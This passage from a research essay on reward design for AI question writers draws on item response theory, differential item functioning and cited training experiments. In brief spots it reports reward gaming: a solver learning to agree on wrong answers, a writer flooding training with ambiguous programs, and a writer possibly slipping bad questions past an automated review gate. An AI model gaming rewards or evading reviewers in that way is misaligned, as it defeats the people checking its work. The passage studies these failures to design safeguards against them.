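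It's probably safer to prevent the problem when writing the questions. For example, we could require questions in pairs, one with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No", and count a model as successful only if it answers both correctly.

Psychometricians have long looked for a related problem, differential item functioning (DIF). A question shows DIF if test-takers of equal ability from two groups have different chances of solving it. Glas's *Item response theory in educational assessment and evaluation* lists checking for DIF as one of the standard uses of item response theory. For language models, the groups could be model families.

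DIF can look like good discrimination. Suppose eight models are ranked by ability, with models 1, 2, 3 and 5 from one family and models 4, 6, 7 and 8 from another. A question uses a format that only the first family was trained on, so all four of its models solve it and the others fail. The question's correlation with ability rank is 0.76, although the question only distinguishes the two families. The only sign of this is that model 5 succeeds where the stronger model 4 fails.

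We could find such questions by comparing models of similar ability from different families. This takes several models per family, which conflicts with the need for unrelated models, so the panel should contain a few models from each of many families. Family differences seem to be common. Takayama and Shimizu plotted models' estimated ability against the average probability they gave to the correct answer on questions about government and politics, and found that models derived from Mistral formed a separate band.

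A question can favour one family of models and still be fair. For example, one developer's models may know more about Chinese history, so they would do better on a fair question about it. Statistics can show that a question favours a family, but someone has to decide whether the reason is part of the trait being measured.

### Building the reward in four steps

No single reward in the first table avoids all these problems, but a combination might. The table shows how far researchers have tested each part.

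| Step | Tested in training a writer? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pay nothing for invalid questions | yes, for programming tasks | writers with more broken questions tended to discriminate less in BenchBench |
| Pay for ordered separation on held-out models | only the ordered part, with fixed solvers | SSP-Bench selected and tested questions on different panels |
| Reduce the payment for uncertainty | no | simulations of adaptive tests |
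| Pay only for information the bank lacks | no | adaptive tests, and the choice of criteria for grading answers |

The validity gate comes first. It rejects questions that have a wrong answer key, have more than one reasonable answer or test the wrong trait. It should set the reward for these questions to zero instead of subtracting a penalty, because a writer could offset a penalty by scoring well elsewhere.

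In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write short Python programs and to predict their output. They tested a gate that admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. The writer's reward was always the solver's failure rate, but they varied whether they calculated each role's reward from the true output or from the model's own answers.

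With the gate, the solver's accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% under all three combinations of rewards tested. Without the gate, accuracy fell below 1% under all four. When the solver was rewarded for agreeing with its own other answers, it learned to agree on wrong ones. When the reward used the true output, the writer filled the training data with programs whose output was ambiguous or changed from run to run.

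The researchers repeated the experiment in a small artificial language where every program has exactly one output. There, a solver rewarded for the true output stayed near its starting accuracy even without the gate. This suggests that ambiguous questions caused the collapse in Python.

Small leaks can also matter. When the gate let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's self-agreement reward and its true accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test questions held up until the leak was much larger, so a developer who watched only that figure could miss the growing gap.

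Running a program twice is an easy and reliable check, but most subjects have no equivalent. A gate there would need human reviewers or a model trained on their decisions. *Automated item evaluation* (2026) predicts whether reviewers will accept or reject an exam question from critiques that a language model writes. A model being trained to write questions might learn to get bad ones past such a gate, so people would still need to check a random sample of the accepted questions.

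For the second step, we use the anchor bank to divide a panel into stronger and weaker models on the chosen trait. The reward is the stronger group's success rate minus the weaker group's. For alignment, the groups could instead be models with and without a planted fault, as in Bloom's known-groups comparison. If we choose among several drafts, we must calculate the reward using different models from the ones we used to choose.

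The third step subtracts one standard error from the difference in solve rates. If eight of ten stronger models solve a question and three of ten weaker ones do, the difference is 0.5 and its standard error is 0.19, so the writer's reward is 0.31. The reward is zero for a question that every model solves. If every model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, the reward averages about −0.22, provided that negative rewards are allowed.

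If only one of the ten stronger models solves a question, and none of the weaker ones do, this caution leaves the writer with almost no reward. Yet that question could be what we need to separate the best models. We could move the dividing line higher up the ranking, but then the stronger group would contain very few models. Asking each of them several times would reduce the effect of luck on its results, but it wouldn't make the group larger.

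The last step replaces a positive payment with one for added information. If the bank already gives information I at the ability we care about, and the new question gives i, the writer could earn

ln((I + i) / I)

where i comes from a cautious estimate of discrimination. The earlier bank of 20 questions, all with a = 2 and b = 0, gives only 1.41 units of information at an ability of 2. A question with a = 2 and b = 2 adds 1 unit and earns 0.54. A second, independent question like it earns 0.35, because it fills a smaller gap.

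This formula would also give a reward of 0.35 for an exact copy of another question, which adds nothing. So we need a separate check for questions whose results agree more closely than ability can explain, like the near-duplicates in the IEA study. The bank can then count them as one question.

### Information-based selection in Rubric Rewards

The closest test of the last step concerns grading. When a task has no single right answer, developers often have a judge model check each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the main side effect". The reward is usually the share of available points the answer earns. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats each criterion as a test question and each answer as a test-taker.

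The system predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text and updates these predictions during training. It then estimates an answer's quality as the value that best explains which criteria the answer met. Two answers with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards.

To reduce judging, the system can pick the criterion that gives the most information about the current group of answers, have the judge check it, update the quality estimates and pick again. When the judge checked all the criteria, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more of them than one trained with the usual reward. Checking only a selected half lost nearly all of that gain, leaving the model within 0.1 points of the usual method with all the criteria.

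Discrimination contributed little to the predictions. The system scored 79.5 out of 100 at predicting whether an answer would meet a criterion, and 79.4 when every criterion had the same discrimination. Most of the benefit seems to have come from estimating difficulty and using an answer's other results. Each condition had only one training run, so small differences between methods could be chance.

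The experiment shows that information can guide selection while a model is learning. But the rubrics already existed, and the model learned to write better answers rather than better criteria. A question writer would have more opportunity to exploit mistakes in the information estimates, because it could change the questions.

A direct test would be to train two copies of the same writer, one with Ask-E's reward and the other with the four-step reward, using the same total number of solver answers for each. Researchers could then give both writers' questions to new models from other families and compare how much information each set adds to the anchor bank. Using equal totals matters because the four-step reward needs about 20 answers per question and Ask-E needs only a few, so Ask-E's writer could practise on several times as many questions from the same number of answers.
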